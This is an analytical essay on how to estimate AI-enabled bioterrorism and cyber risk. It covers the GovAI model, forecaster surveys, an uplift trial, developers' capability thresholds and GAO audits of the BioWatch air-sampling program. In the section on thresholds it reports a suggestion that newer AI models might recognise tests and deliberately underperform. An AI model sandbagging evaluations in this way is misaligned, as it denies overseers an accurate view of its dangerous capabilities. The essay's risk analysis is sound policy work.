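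Anterola and colleagues ran a similar check on their cyber estimate. They estimated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm. Roughly 73 percent of this came from unsophisticated attacks such as phishing, where they judged AI-assisted defense to be most advanced. When they assumed that better defenses would prevent 25, 50 or 75 percent of that part, the total fell to about $55 billion, $43 billion and $31 billion. Even if defenses stopped all of the unsophisticated attacks, some $18 billion would remain, far above their threshold of $1 billion a year, so their conclusion about public access didn't depend on the strength of defenses against those attacks. Their conclusion about access limited to vetted users was much less secure, because a modest change in the assumptions could move that estimate across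 the threshold. They took the baseline for existing cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, from other researchers' work, but they chose how to divide it among kinds of attack and how far restricted access would reduce the harm. They did not test the effect of better defenses against skilled attackers.

How useful it is to learn a quantity depends on more than how uncertain it is. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson 1984) reprints an example that Howard devised in the 1960s. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to $2 million. Learning its own cost before bidding is worth about $10,000 to the company, while learning the rival bid is worth about $281,000. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain but 27 times as valuable to know, because the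 company can bid just below it. Learning both is worth about $302,000, slightly more than the two values added together.

Secrets about attackers and secrets about defenses could be more useful together than separately. If a developer learns that defenses are poor in general, it may have no obvious way to act on that. If it also learns which kinds of attack hostile groups are considering, it can tighten its safeguards against those attacks.

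The test has limits, several of which the National Research Council's 2009 committee described. Analysts need a definite list of options to apply it, and they must predict how the decision-maker would respond to each finding, which is rarely realistic when no fixed rule governs the decision. The information is also almost always imperfect. The test measures what a fact is worth to only one decision, so a secret that is useless to a developer choosing safeguards could still be valuable to an official deciding which drugs to buy.

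The committee recommended a looser version for most cases, in which one explains in words how the information would change someone's choice and what would be better as a result. It is reasonable to ask anyone who says that outsiders need the secret record to name a decision it would change. The committee applied the same standard to the Environmental Protection Agency's practice of classifying chemicals as "known" or "likely" causes of cancer. The agency often treats the two alike when it estimates risk and regulates, so the committee saw little reason to spend time and money telling them apart without a clear need.

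Harm can also occur while decision-makers wait for information. If obtaining clearances and agreeing on a value for d took two years, and the model was available throughout, the extra harm in those years would have to be subtracted from the benefit of a better decision.

### Where a single value for defenses breaks down

The value of d varies with the kind of attack, since a drug that works well against one organism may do nothing against another. Suppose two kinds of attack, A and B, are equally frequent and equally deadly without defenses, and that d is 0.9 against A and 0.3 against B. With the same overall frequency and H as before, the average is 5 deaths a year from A and 35 from B. If AI triples successful attacks of type A only, the total rises from 40 to 50. If it triples type B only, the total rises to 110. The number of successful attacks doubles in both cases, but harm increases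 by a quarter in the first and nearly triples in the second.

So even a relative claim about harm can depend on d. The term d cancels only if AI raises the frequency of every kind of attack by the same factor, or if the defenses work equally well against every kind, including those that AI does not affect. A claim about the number of successful attacks requires neither condition, so an analyst who has measured only uplift would do better to make that claim.

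Attackers who know about the defenses will not divide their efforts evenly. If everyone who would have attempted A switched to B and succeeded as often, average harm would rise from 40 deaths a year to 70, even with the same detectors and drugs. Improving the defense against A from 0.9 to 0.99 would then save no lives. But a reputation for strong defenses could discourage some people from trying at all, so a higher d would lower N.

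The Department of Homeland Security calculated risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council's 2010 review accepted the three terms as a way to organize thinking but called their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the terms depend on one another. The committee explained that an intelligent adversary exploits opportunities where vulnerabilities and consequences are high. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, also warned that methods based on the product could misdirect spending on protection.

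Multiplication works much better for floods, because storms do not seek out weak points. The committee used the levees of New Orleans to illustrate vulnerability to flooding. During Hurricane Katrina, water rose over some levees because the surge was higher than they were designed for. Others collapsed at water levels they should have withstood, because the soil beneath them was weaker than engineers had expected. An official estimate of how well the levees would hold would have been too optimistic, even if the people making it had full access to the plans.

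An average also doesn't show the size of each disaster. An attack that kills 80,000 people once in a thousand years and one that kills 20,000 once in 250 years both average 80 deaths a year. A government that fears the collapse of its hospitals more than smaller, more frequent attacks will not regard these two risks as equal. For such a government, d matters more than the formula suggests because it determines how severe the worst attack would be.

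Finally, d combines several layers of defense that depend on one another. Suppose that air samplers have a 50 percent chance of giving a timely warning, that doctors have an independent 80 percent chance of noticing in time, and that either is enough. The chance of a timely warning is 90 percent. If workers can get drugs to half of the people who need them, and the drugs save 80 percent of those they reach, d is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36. A perfect warning system would raise d only to 0.40, while getting drugs to 90 percent of people would raise it to about 0.65. If nobody could hand out the drugs, d would be zero even with perfect detectors.

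In this example, a secret report that the samplers did not work at all would lower d only from 0.36 to 0.32, because doctors would still notice most attacks. The actual loss could be larger, since an earlier warning gives workers more time to distribute drugs, and doctors might also be slow to recognize a threat that the samplers miss. An official who knows only about the samplers could not tell how large the loss was.

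## What published estimates of AI biological risk assume about defenses

The main published estimates of AI biological risk contain no separate figure for how well defenses work. Some include the effect of defenses in other numbers, such as the chance that an outbreak spreads or the number of people an epidemic kills. Others rely on each forecaster's private assumption about defenses. To judge whether secret knowledge would correct an estimate, one first has to find out which of its numbers that knowledge would change.

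### The GovAI model

The most detailed public estimate is Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report. It covers one scenario, in which up to five people make a virus and cause an epidemic, meaning an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti regards the result as a lower bound on the total risk because it leaves out states, larger groups and organisms that do not spread from person to person.

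The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people in the world with enough education and money to attempt it;
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as the police;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

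The first four quantities in the previous section's formula give the number of successful releases, N × P. The last two combine the severity of the virus with the effect of the defenses.

Righetti chose values by comparing terrorism case studies, records of other rare crimes, interviews with specialists and a survey of forecasters. He then ran 100,000 simulations to see how the uncertainties combined. He estimates that, without further advances in AI, about 89,000 people could make a virus and get past the obstacles. He puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent and expected deaths at 2,000 a year.

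He then supposes that future AI systems enable an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates in a controlled trial to make a virus within three months, and that they help people write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to 1.0 percent, because most of the newly capable people lack the doctorates in laboratory biology that he associates with a higher rate of attempts. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year.

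Righetti gets from one scenario to the other by raising the laboratory success rates and the share of people without such doctorates who would try. He leaves unchanged the chance of a release becoming an epidemic and the death toll of an epidemic. The sevenfold increase would therefore be the same however strong the defenses were, as long as AI did not weaken them, but the extra 12,000 deaths a year depend on the strength of the defenses.

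### Where the defenses are

The third quantity includes police work and the screening of DNA orders. These act before a release, so they are not biodefense in the sense used here, but they are the most visible defenses in the model, and their figures are easy to misread. The figures are about 67 percent for biologists with doctorates and 33 percent or less for everyone else. Righetti's summary tables label them as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but his calculations treat them as the share who get through. A reader who trusted the label would think that trained biologists were about twice as likely to be caught as novices, when Righetti thinks they are about twice as likely to get through.

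Righetti first accounts for biodefense in the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, estimated at about 20 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 40 percent. This figure rests on three guesses. Two concern the virus the attacker would choose, and the third is an 80 percent chance that the virus spreads despite countermeasures such as quarantine. Expected deaths would be a quarter higher if countermeasures never contained an outbreak, and about three eighths lower if they contained half of all outbreaks.

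Righetti explains this part of the model less fully than the others because he considers the details sensitive. He relied heavily on private conversations with specialists, and in a footnote he offers to share more with some decision makers on request. Outsiders can try their own values in an online version of the model, but they can't check the reasoning behind his. He gave little weight to the survey answers on this point. Many respondents seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures, as the question intended, so the answers probably mixed forecasts for defended and undefended populations.

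Righetti's estimate of the death toll also includes the effect of biodefense, but not as a separate number. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, based on natural epidemics. People tried to limit the harm in those epidemics too, with quarantine, hospitals and, more recently, vaccines, so the historical death tolls already reflect those efforts. In terms of the formula, Righetti has estimated H × (1 − d) as a single quantity, with d fixed at its average in past epidemics.

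That average could be too high or too low for a future attack. One of his historical sources goes back to 1600, and modern medicine should do better than the defenses of most of that period. But an attacker might look for a virus that existing drugs and vaccines handle badly, whereas no one chooses the virus in a natural epidemic. One reviewer of Righetti's estimates thought that developers could make a vaccine sooner if they knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start, and another expected the world to respond to a new pandemic much as it had to COVID-19.

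In a further scenario, AI also helps someone find a new and more dangerous virus. Righetti raises the chance of an epidemic to 30 percent and the death toll to 10 million, which brings expected deaths to 52,000 a year. The scenario includes viruses that escape existing vaccines, so the fourfold rise in the death toll reflects both greater severity and weaker defenses. He does not say how much each contributes.

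### How close the result is to a decision

Righetti compares his result with the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The definition, as he quotes it, covers killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. He uses $100 billion as the threshold. He follows US government practice in valuing each prevented death at $8.75 million, so 12,000 extra deaths a year come to about $105 billion.

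At that value, $100 billion corresponds to about 11,400 deaths, so the estimate is only about 5 percent above that threshold. The estimate would fall below the threshold if defenses averted just 5 percent more of the deaths than the historical record implies. Righetti also asked six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) to review the model and give their own figures. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without the AI advance and 8,000 with it. The extra 6,000 deaths are valued at about $53 billion. For the specialists alone, the medians were 5,000 and 7,000, a difference valued at less than $20 billion.

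Secret knowledge of defenses may not settle whether an attack would meet OpenAI's definition, because the definition is much less precise than the arithmetic. It also covers harm to "thousands of people", which describes 12,000, 6,000 and 2,000 deaths equally well. The dollar figure depends on a moral choice about the value assigned to each death, which people can debate without secret information. Righetti notes that lower values are defensible for a worldwide population. Using $3 million, one of the values he cites, would reduce the estimate from $105 billion to $36 billion.

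The other terms of the model are also uncertain by much more than 5 percent. The table gives Righetti's 90 percent ranges without the AI advance, using the figures for science and engineering graduates where he separates groups.

| Quantity | 90 percent range | Top of range divided by bottom | Does biodefense affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 million to 40 million | 4 | No |
| Laboratory success | 0.1 to 4 percent | 40 | No |
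| Getting past practical obstacles | 10 to 70 percent | 7 | No |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.003 to 0.3 | 100 | Only if it deters attackers |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 10 to 40 percent | 4 | Partly |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 | Partly |

Expected deaths change in proportion to the share of harm that gets through defenses, even when other terms in the estimate have wide ranges. However, knowledge about those other terms could change the estimate more. For one toxin, Righetti notes that public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told him that the true number of people who intend to use it is above ten a year, more than 30 times as many. If intelligence agencies know of a similar gap for epidemic viruses, that secret would change the estimate more than almost any plausible secret about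 hospitals or stockpiles. Righetti also suggests that agencies with private information are better placed than outside researchers to reduce this uncertainty about attackers.

Another reason not to read much into the 5 percent is that Righetti's headline figures are medians, while expected harm is an average. Half of the simulations gave more deaths than the median and half gave fewer. (This also seems to be why the 2,000 figure doesn't equal 0.15 percent of 2.5 million, which is 3,750.) A few very large results can pull an average far above the median. If nine simulations gave 1,000 deaths and a tenth gave a million, the median would be 1,000 and the average about 101,000.

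Righetti's 90 percent range for expected deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year without the AI advance and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the simulated results follow a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, as his ranges roughly suggest, the average would be about 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without the advance and 60,000 to 80,000 with it. AI would then add 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year, though this is a rough calculation that Righetti does not make himself. On these numbers, defenses would have to avert more than three quarters of the deaths left in his model before AI's contribution fell below $100 billion.

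An average of this kind depends heavily on rare, very large epidemics, which are the hardest to estimate. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. The reviewers' ranges widened from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

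### What forecasters had in mind

Other estimates come from asking people for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The institute asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist said 0.3 percent. Assuming that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median specialist said 1.5 percent.

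Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. Taken literally, the condition for the specialists' 1.5 percent estimate was met within months of their answers. But people who expect an event in the 2030s may imagine it happening in a different world, so 1.5 percent may not be their estimate of the present risk.

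To estimate the probability of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, forecasters in this survey had to judge how quickly doctors would notice it and how well governments would respond. A forecaster who trusts the response should give a lower probability than one who does not, even if they agree about attackers and AI. The published answer is a single number, so readers cannot tell whether two forecasts differ because the forecasters disagree about defenses or about attackers and AI.

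The institute did ask about safeguards. In one scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, and the median specialist put the risk at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if governments and companies adopted two sets of measures. Developers would not release the most capable models for download and would protect them against users who try to bypass their safety rules. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. Both sets of measures act before an attack. The institute's summary describes no scenario with faster detection, larger stockpiles or a better emergency response. The survey therefore suggests how much prevention might reduce the risk but gives no comparable figure for biodefense.

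The agreement between the GovAI estimate and this survey is also less independent than it appears. Righetti used the survey as one of his sources, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed his work, although he did not know their views when he recruited them. He also showed all his reviewers a draft with his reasoning, which may have moved their answers closer to his.

### A laboratory trial that moved the forecasts

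In February 2026, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, published a randomized trial of how well novices do laboratory work with and without AI. The 153 participants had eight weeks, all the materials they needed and very little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models available in the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The three core tasks were among those needed to reconstruct a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent of participants completed all three, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

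If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent about five and four people. A trial with so few successes could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models it tested were also more than a year old by October 2026. The trial is good evidence that those models did not make novices competent in eight weeks, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects or later models.

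Forecasters had expected much more from AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median prediction was 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent, while superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them uncertain.

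The virologists' error suggests that expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities where data are missing, may be an unreliable way to fill the gap in knowledge about defenses. The virologists misjudged how other people would perform at tasks that virologists know well. A panel of biodefense officials estimating how well cities would distribute drugs would also be predicting other people's performance, and no trial could reveal their error afterwards.

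Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded. Under that scenario, their median forecast for an outbreak was 0.7 percent.

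A fivefold gain in laboratory success may have only roughly doubled the forecast partly because the forecast covers outbreaks from laboratory accidents as well as attacks. If a third of the 0.3 percent came from attacks, and attacks became five times as frequent while accidents stayed the same, the total would be exactly 0.7 percent. The forecasters may also have thought that other obstacles would remain. Both the 0.3 and the 0.7 percent forecasts depend on an assumption about defenses, which Active Site's laboratory work could not have tested.

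### Why nobody has set a threshold in numbers

Anterola and colleagues wanted a single minimum standard that every developer could apply. They proposed one for cyberattacks, based on a test in which an AI agent tries to break into a simulated corporate network, but concluded in July 2026 that the evidence for biology was "too thin to support a quantitative floor".

Anterola and colleagues looked for a test whose ceiling current models had not reached, that more than one organization had validated, and that covered an attack from beginning to end. No biological test met all three criteria. Anthropic's planning trials came closest, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the twofold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign, but Opus 4.6 was slightly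 less helpful. Because the trials were small and the published figures have no margins of error, Anterola and colleagues think the rise and fall could be due to chance. They also suggest that newer models might recognize a test and deliberately underperform.

Under the proposal, developers would ideally eventually share an uplift ratio based on estimates from a panel of specialists. Simulations would turn those estimates into a range of possible ratios, and the standard would apply if the ratio exceeded a set level in at least a tenth of the simulations. The proposal calls for biodefense practitioners on the panel because they understand how well the barriers at each stage are likely to perform.

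Anterola and colleagues account for defenses differently than Righetti's model does. They divide an attack into six stages, the last of which is getting past DNA screening, disease surveillance and investigators, so the attacker's chance of success already reflects some detection. Multiplying that chance by a death toll from natural epidemics would risk the double counting described earlier, since surveillance also limited those epidemics. The proposed standard requires gains at three earlier stages, where practical skill and physical work are the main barriers, but not at the last one. A panel could apply most of it without knowing how well surveillance works.

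### Company thresholds

Only some of the thresholds that developers publish require a value for defenses. The previous section compared two thresholds, and this one extends the comparison to five. The table draws on Anterola and colleagues, who cover three companies' frameworks as of July 2026. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's lower and upper thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Does applying it require a value for defenses? |
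|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people | Hardly |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | A rough judgment |
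| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | A rough judgment |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources, so that expected harm rises "at severe scale" | Yes |

Anthropic's wording is about capability, but a weapon's potential for catastrophe depends partly on how doctors and governments could respond. The comparison with COVID-19 shows this, because lockdowns and vaccines reduced that pandemic's toll. In its policy, Anthropic also asks a developer to argue convincingly that a model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. Better defenses lower that likelihood, though a developer could satisfy the requirement by showing that the model gives attackers no significant help.

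In practice, vague wording has been a bigger obstacle than missing information about defenses. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold, and that "many models already" give significant help on a literal reading of the upper one. It said it would probably revise the text. Meanwhile, it has continued to treat newer models as having crossed the lower threshold, a precaution it first took with Claude Opus 4.

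Of the five thresholds, only Google DeepMind's is defined in terms of expected harm. In November 2025 the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. A developer can conclude this without estimating how strong defenses are if the model gives attackers little help, because a very small increase in successful attacks adds little harm even where defenses are poor. The developer needs an estimate when a model clearly does help attackers and it must decide whether the added harm is severe.

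Capability thresholds still depend on assumptions about defenses. OpenAI had to decide that helping novices make known threats was serious enough to deserve a threshold, based on a view of how much harm would follow. The company makes that judgment once, when it writes the policy, and doesn't have to repeat it for each model. Righetti's calculation in effect checks that judgment, and if defenses turned out to be far better or worse than past epidemics suggest, the correction would belong in the policy.

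### Which secrets would matter

The harm from different attacks depends on different layers of biodefense, so a secret that would greatly change one estimate may be useless for another. None of Righetti's six quantities covers air sampling, which is reasonable because the federal samplers, known as BioWatch, are meant for large airborne releases. A small release of a contagious virus would more likely be discovered when patients went to their doctors, and by then most of the harm would come from people infecting one another. Learning how well BioWatch detects releases would therefore barely change his result.

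| Scenario | Defenses with the most effect on the toll | Official information that could change an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A lone attacker releases a contagious virus | Diagnosis in clinics, isolation of patients, rapid production of vaccines and tests | Intelligence on attempts, unpublished results on drugs and vaccines, findings from response exercises |
| An organized group releases a large amount of an organism that does not spread between people | Early warning, stockpiled drugs, local distribution | Detector performance, contents of the stockpile, results of distribution exercises |
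| An attacker uses a new virus found with AI | Recognition of an unfamiliar disease, development of new vaccines | Unpublished research on vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses |

The public record is also better for contagious outbreaks than for other scenarios. COVID-19 tested diagnosis, hospitals, public compliance and vaccine production, and researchers have published a great deal about where they failed. Officials may know more about particular drugs, but they learned from the same pandemic as everyone else. The public has no comparable experience of a large airborne release of an organism that does not spread between people, and agencies hold test results and plans that outsiders lack. Access to classified information would therefore probably help most with the scenarios that the best-known public estimates leave out.

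Modeling those scenarios also requires different intelligence about attackers. Righetti sets them aside partly because moderately resourced groups may already be capable of some attacks, so AI would add less. If so, N × P without AI is higher for such groups and the uplift ratio is lower, but the marginal harm could still be large because a small proportional increase applies to a larger number. An analyst with a security clearance might improve on the GovAI estimate more by modeling an organized group from the start than by correcting the figures for a lone attacker.

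## BioWatch and whether anyone knows how well it detects

Officials may have secret knowledge that would correct an outsider's estimate of how well the defenses work. BioWatch is a good test of this because it is a single federal program with one purpose, and auditors with access to unpublished records have examined it several times. They found that in 2015 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) itself did not know what kinds and sizes of attack the system could reliably detect.

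### A rushed start and a failed replacement

The president announced BioWatch early in 2003. According to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit of the program, DHS adapted equipment already used for other kinds of air monitoring and had samplers running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days. It added ten more areas in 2005. The department was new and the anthrax letters were recent, so its officials preferred an immature system to none. That choice was defensible, but it meant that most of the testing had to come after the purchase.

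DHS had begun work on a replacement in 2003, the year BioWatch launched. BioWatch can take up to 36 hours to produce a result because workers collect the filters by hand and take them to laboratories for analysis. The third-generation system was to be a "lab-in-a-box" that would automatically sample the air, analyze it and report the result in under six hours. An automatic system that the program tried in 2008 crashed repeatedly. DHS asked for bids that year, and five companies responded. Two received contracts, but only one company's system completed the tests of 2010 and 2011, because the other failed to meet the program's requirements.

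The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed BioWatch in 2011. According to GAO, they questioned whether the existing system could detect attacks and whether its positive results were reliable, and said DHS had deployed it too quickly to test it properly. They also doubted that early detection would help much unless cities could respond effectively, and wanted the program better connected to ordinary disease surveillance.

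In 2012, GAO criticized DHS for approving the purchase of the third-generation replacement in 2009 without comparing a full set of alternatives or weighing their costs and benefits. DHS then commissioned the comparison, and in April 2014 it canceled the system because the advantages of automation did not justify the cost.

DHS originally set the canceled system's required sensitivity according to what the technology could achieve, because it lacked the analytical tools to work out what the mission needed. It later revised the figure using a computer model, but GAO found that the link between the revised figure and the program's goal remained uncertain.

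### Test results without a pass mark

Without a replacement, DHS had to decide whether to spend money on the old system. GAO asked what that system could do. The answer depends on whether one tests a single component (such as the filter), a complete detector (one sampler and the laboratory work on its samples), or a whole network of detectors across a city. The network's performance is what matters in an attack, but nobody can measure it directly, because that would mean releasing dangerous organisms where people live.

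DHS had commissioned four main tests of BioWatch, one of a complete detector and three of components. To work out from such results how well a system would detect an attack on a city, engineers normally decide what size of attack it must detect and how reliably, and then calculate how sensitive each detector has to be. Testers compare the measured sensitivity with that figure, which is called a technical performance requirement.

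DHS wanted BioWatch to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties (people who fall ill, not all of whom would die), and it had test results for the system. But officials told the auditors that in the 12 years since deployment they had never set performance requirements linking those results to that objective. Without such requirements, DHS had no standard for judging whether the results were good enough.

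The officials nevertheless said the system met its objective, citing computer models. GAO reviewed the examples they provided. One set of studies, led by Sandia National Laboratories, a government research center, modeled hypothetical systems with a range of sensitivities and ideally placed samplers. It included no conclusions about the system DHS had deployed. Another set, which DHS used to choose sites for samplers, relied on a 2004 test of an earlier version of the equipment. No study had used the best test results and the real network to calculate the chance of detecting an attack of the stated size, while accounting for uncertainty in both.

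DHS also preferred a measure, "fraction of population protected," that does not show how often BioWatch would meet its own objective. It is roughly the system's chance of detecting a simulated attack, weighted so that attacks infecting more people count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts simulate three attacks, one infecting 170,000 people and two infecting 15,000 each. A system that detects only the largest protects 170,000 of 200,000 people, or 85 percent, but detects only one of the three attacks above the 10,000 mark. A system that detects only the two smaller attacks protects 15 percent of people but detects two of the three.

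GAO found that DHS could not conclude "with any defined level of statistical certainty" that BioWatch would reliably do its job. Some later news reports presented this as a finding that officials could not count on BioWatch to detect an attack, but the audit left open the possibility that the system works well. An earlier outdoor demonstration had shown that the equipment could detect a harmless stand-in for one of its targets, although the testers had not designed it to measure sensitivity.

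### The department's reply

DHS accepted all of GAO's recommendations but disputed the findings behind them. The main recommendation was to make no upgrades until DHS had set performance requirements, assessed the system against them and fully accounted for the uncertainties. DHS said its tests had already established what the system could do, and that these results would be the baseline for future improvements. It said its measure, the fraction of population protected, did link the tests to attacks, and that its models used measured data. It also thought it already understood the uncertainties well enough, though it agreed to gather them into one document by April 2016.

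GAO answered that a baseline drawn from existing results shows only whether a later system is better than the present one, which may be inadequate. When GAO asked how particular values of the preferred measure would show what attacks the system could detect, officials declined to explain. They also said they had not commissioned or produced an analysis that used the best test results to determine this.

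GAO has the stronger argument here. Its auditors were recommending that DHS halt its plans, so DHS had every reason to produce such an analysis if it existed. But "declined to explain" makes it hard to tell ignorance from secrecy, because officials might give that answer in either case.

### What 149 false alarms do and do not show

Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch produced 149 positive results that met the program's criteria for action, and officials linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and others call them false positives. Most came from a harmless natural relative of one of the program's target organisms. Scientists had no reason to check how common such relatives were before BioWatch. DHS changed its laboratory tests in 2011 and 2012, and BioWatch produced no more of these positives after the last change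 through 2014. GAO did not establish whether the changes were responsible, because the yearly numbers had already varied widely for unexplained reasons.

About 600 samplers working daily for most of that period would have produced some two million samples, so fewer than one in 10,000 led to a false alarm. The number of false alarms doesn't measure how many real attacks the system would miss, because a broken detector would raise none.

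False alarms can still weaken the defenses, because people have to act on the warnings. The 149 results average about 12 a year. At that rate, if one large airborne attack occurred every thousand years (an invented figure), officials would see about 12,000 false positives for each real attack. A city health officer would be right to look for other evidence before handing out drugs, but the search would use up some of the time the samplers had saved. At a National Academies workshop on automatic detectors, local officials said they would need complete confidence in a machine before taking drastic steps based on its results.

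### BD21, the second attempt at a replacement

DHS went ahead with an upgrade despite the audit, then dropped it in September 2018 because of its cost and high rate of false alarms. In 2019 it started a program called Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21, to replace BioWatch. Under the plan described in GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), sensors would monitor the air continuously, and machine-learning software would model the normal air in each place and flag anything unusual. A collector would then take a sample, emergency workers would screen it on the spot, and a laboratory would confirm the result. DHS hoped to cut the time to detection to between four and nine hours.

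GAO doubted that the technology was ready. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals similar to those of a dangerous organism. The software was meant to tell them apart, but nobody had developed or used such software to detect biological threats in a civilian city. The program had not yet chosen its technologies. DHS was following its own purchasing rules, but its guide to assessing whether a technology is mature did not adequately cover how to keep the assessors independent. GAO made three recommendations, and DHS accepted them all.

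In November 2021 DHS postponed the main decisions on BD21 to allow more time for planning. In January 2022 it said it would first demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions, and the office responsible for the program announced a review of the department's entire biodefense role. GAO then closed its main 2015 recommendation as "not implemented". It acknowledged that DHS had sponsored workshops and had several national laboratories assess BioWatch's performance, but it did not believe this work met the intent of the recommendation.

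### Withheld results, unhelpful tests and missing tests

An outsider might not know how well BioWatch performs because officials have a figure and withhold it, because their tests cannot measure performance, or because nobody has run the necessary test. Access to secret files would help differently in each case.

| Why the figure is missing | Example from BioWatch | What access would provide |
|---|---|---|
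| Officials know the result and withhold it | Measured sensitivity of the equipment | The result |
| The tests cannot answer the question | Four tests with no performance requirement to compare them with | Material for an analysis that someone still has to do |
| Nobody has run the test | A trial of a city's network against a real release | Nothing |

For 2015, the public record mainly supports the last two explanations. GAO's auditors spent almost two years on the audit, visited a test site, and questioned both the officials in charge and the scientists who had run the tests, so if they reported that an analysis did not exist, it probably didn't. But they had an incomplete view of the work on where to place samplers, because DHS had recorded it in unpublished reports and spreadsheets, and they had to rely partly on officials' descriptions.

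But DHS had nearly all the information needed to estimate BioWatch's chance of detecting a release. It had the measured sensitivity of its detectors and the locations of its samplers (some of which were on the poorly protected website described earlier), and the national laboratories could model how a release would spread. A cleared analyst with those files could have made a rough estimate in a few months, but an outsider could not have made one at all. Critics who argue that outsiders lack essential information are right in this sense, even though no official could have told them the chance of detection.

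Unpublished work since 2015 may have given officials answers that nobody had then, and those answers would be secret. At the time of the audit, testers had no chamber where they could try the complete equipment on live organisms, but the Army was building one. If DHS has used it, officials may now know how a single detector responds to live pathogens and not just to killed or harmless substitutes. The laboratory assessments that DHS sponsored could also have produced a probability of detection for an actual city.

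GAO's decision to close its recommendation suggests that DHS had not got that far by early 2022, and there is no similar check on the years since. DHS has clearly improved at testing proposed equipment. It canceled the 2018 upgrade after a demonstration that tracked harmless substitutes from the air to the final laboratory result, and GAO counted its recommendation about better testing practices as implemented partly for this reason. But learning that an upgrade is not worth buying is easier than learning how well the existing system works, because it only requires comparing the two systems.

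### BioWatch in 2026

BioWatch is still running. DHS's science directorate managed it until 2007, the Office of Health Affairs until 2018, and the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office since then. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports that the program operated around the clock in 32 major metropolitan areas in 2025 and supported more than 1,300 events, trainings and exercises. These figures don't measure how well the system detects. DHS also says that, according to studies, early warning combined with a rapid response would save lives. That is very likely true, but it does not establish that BioWatch would give the warning.

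BioWatch is growing a little. In July 2026, a county government approved an agreement to join it, with DHS paying the entire cost.

BD21 has not replaced BioWatch. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that officials had never significantly updated the system, and that DHS had canceled attempts to modernize it for lack of funding. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, quotes the article and complains that it dwells on air samplers and neglects everything else the government does. The quoted passage does not name BD21, so it does not show whether DHS formally ended that program or let it lapse.

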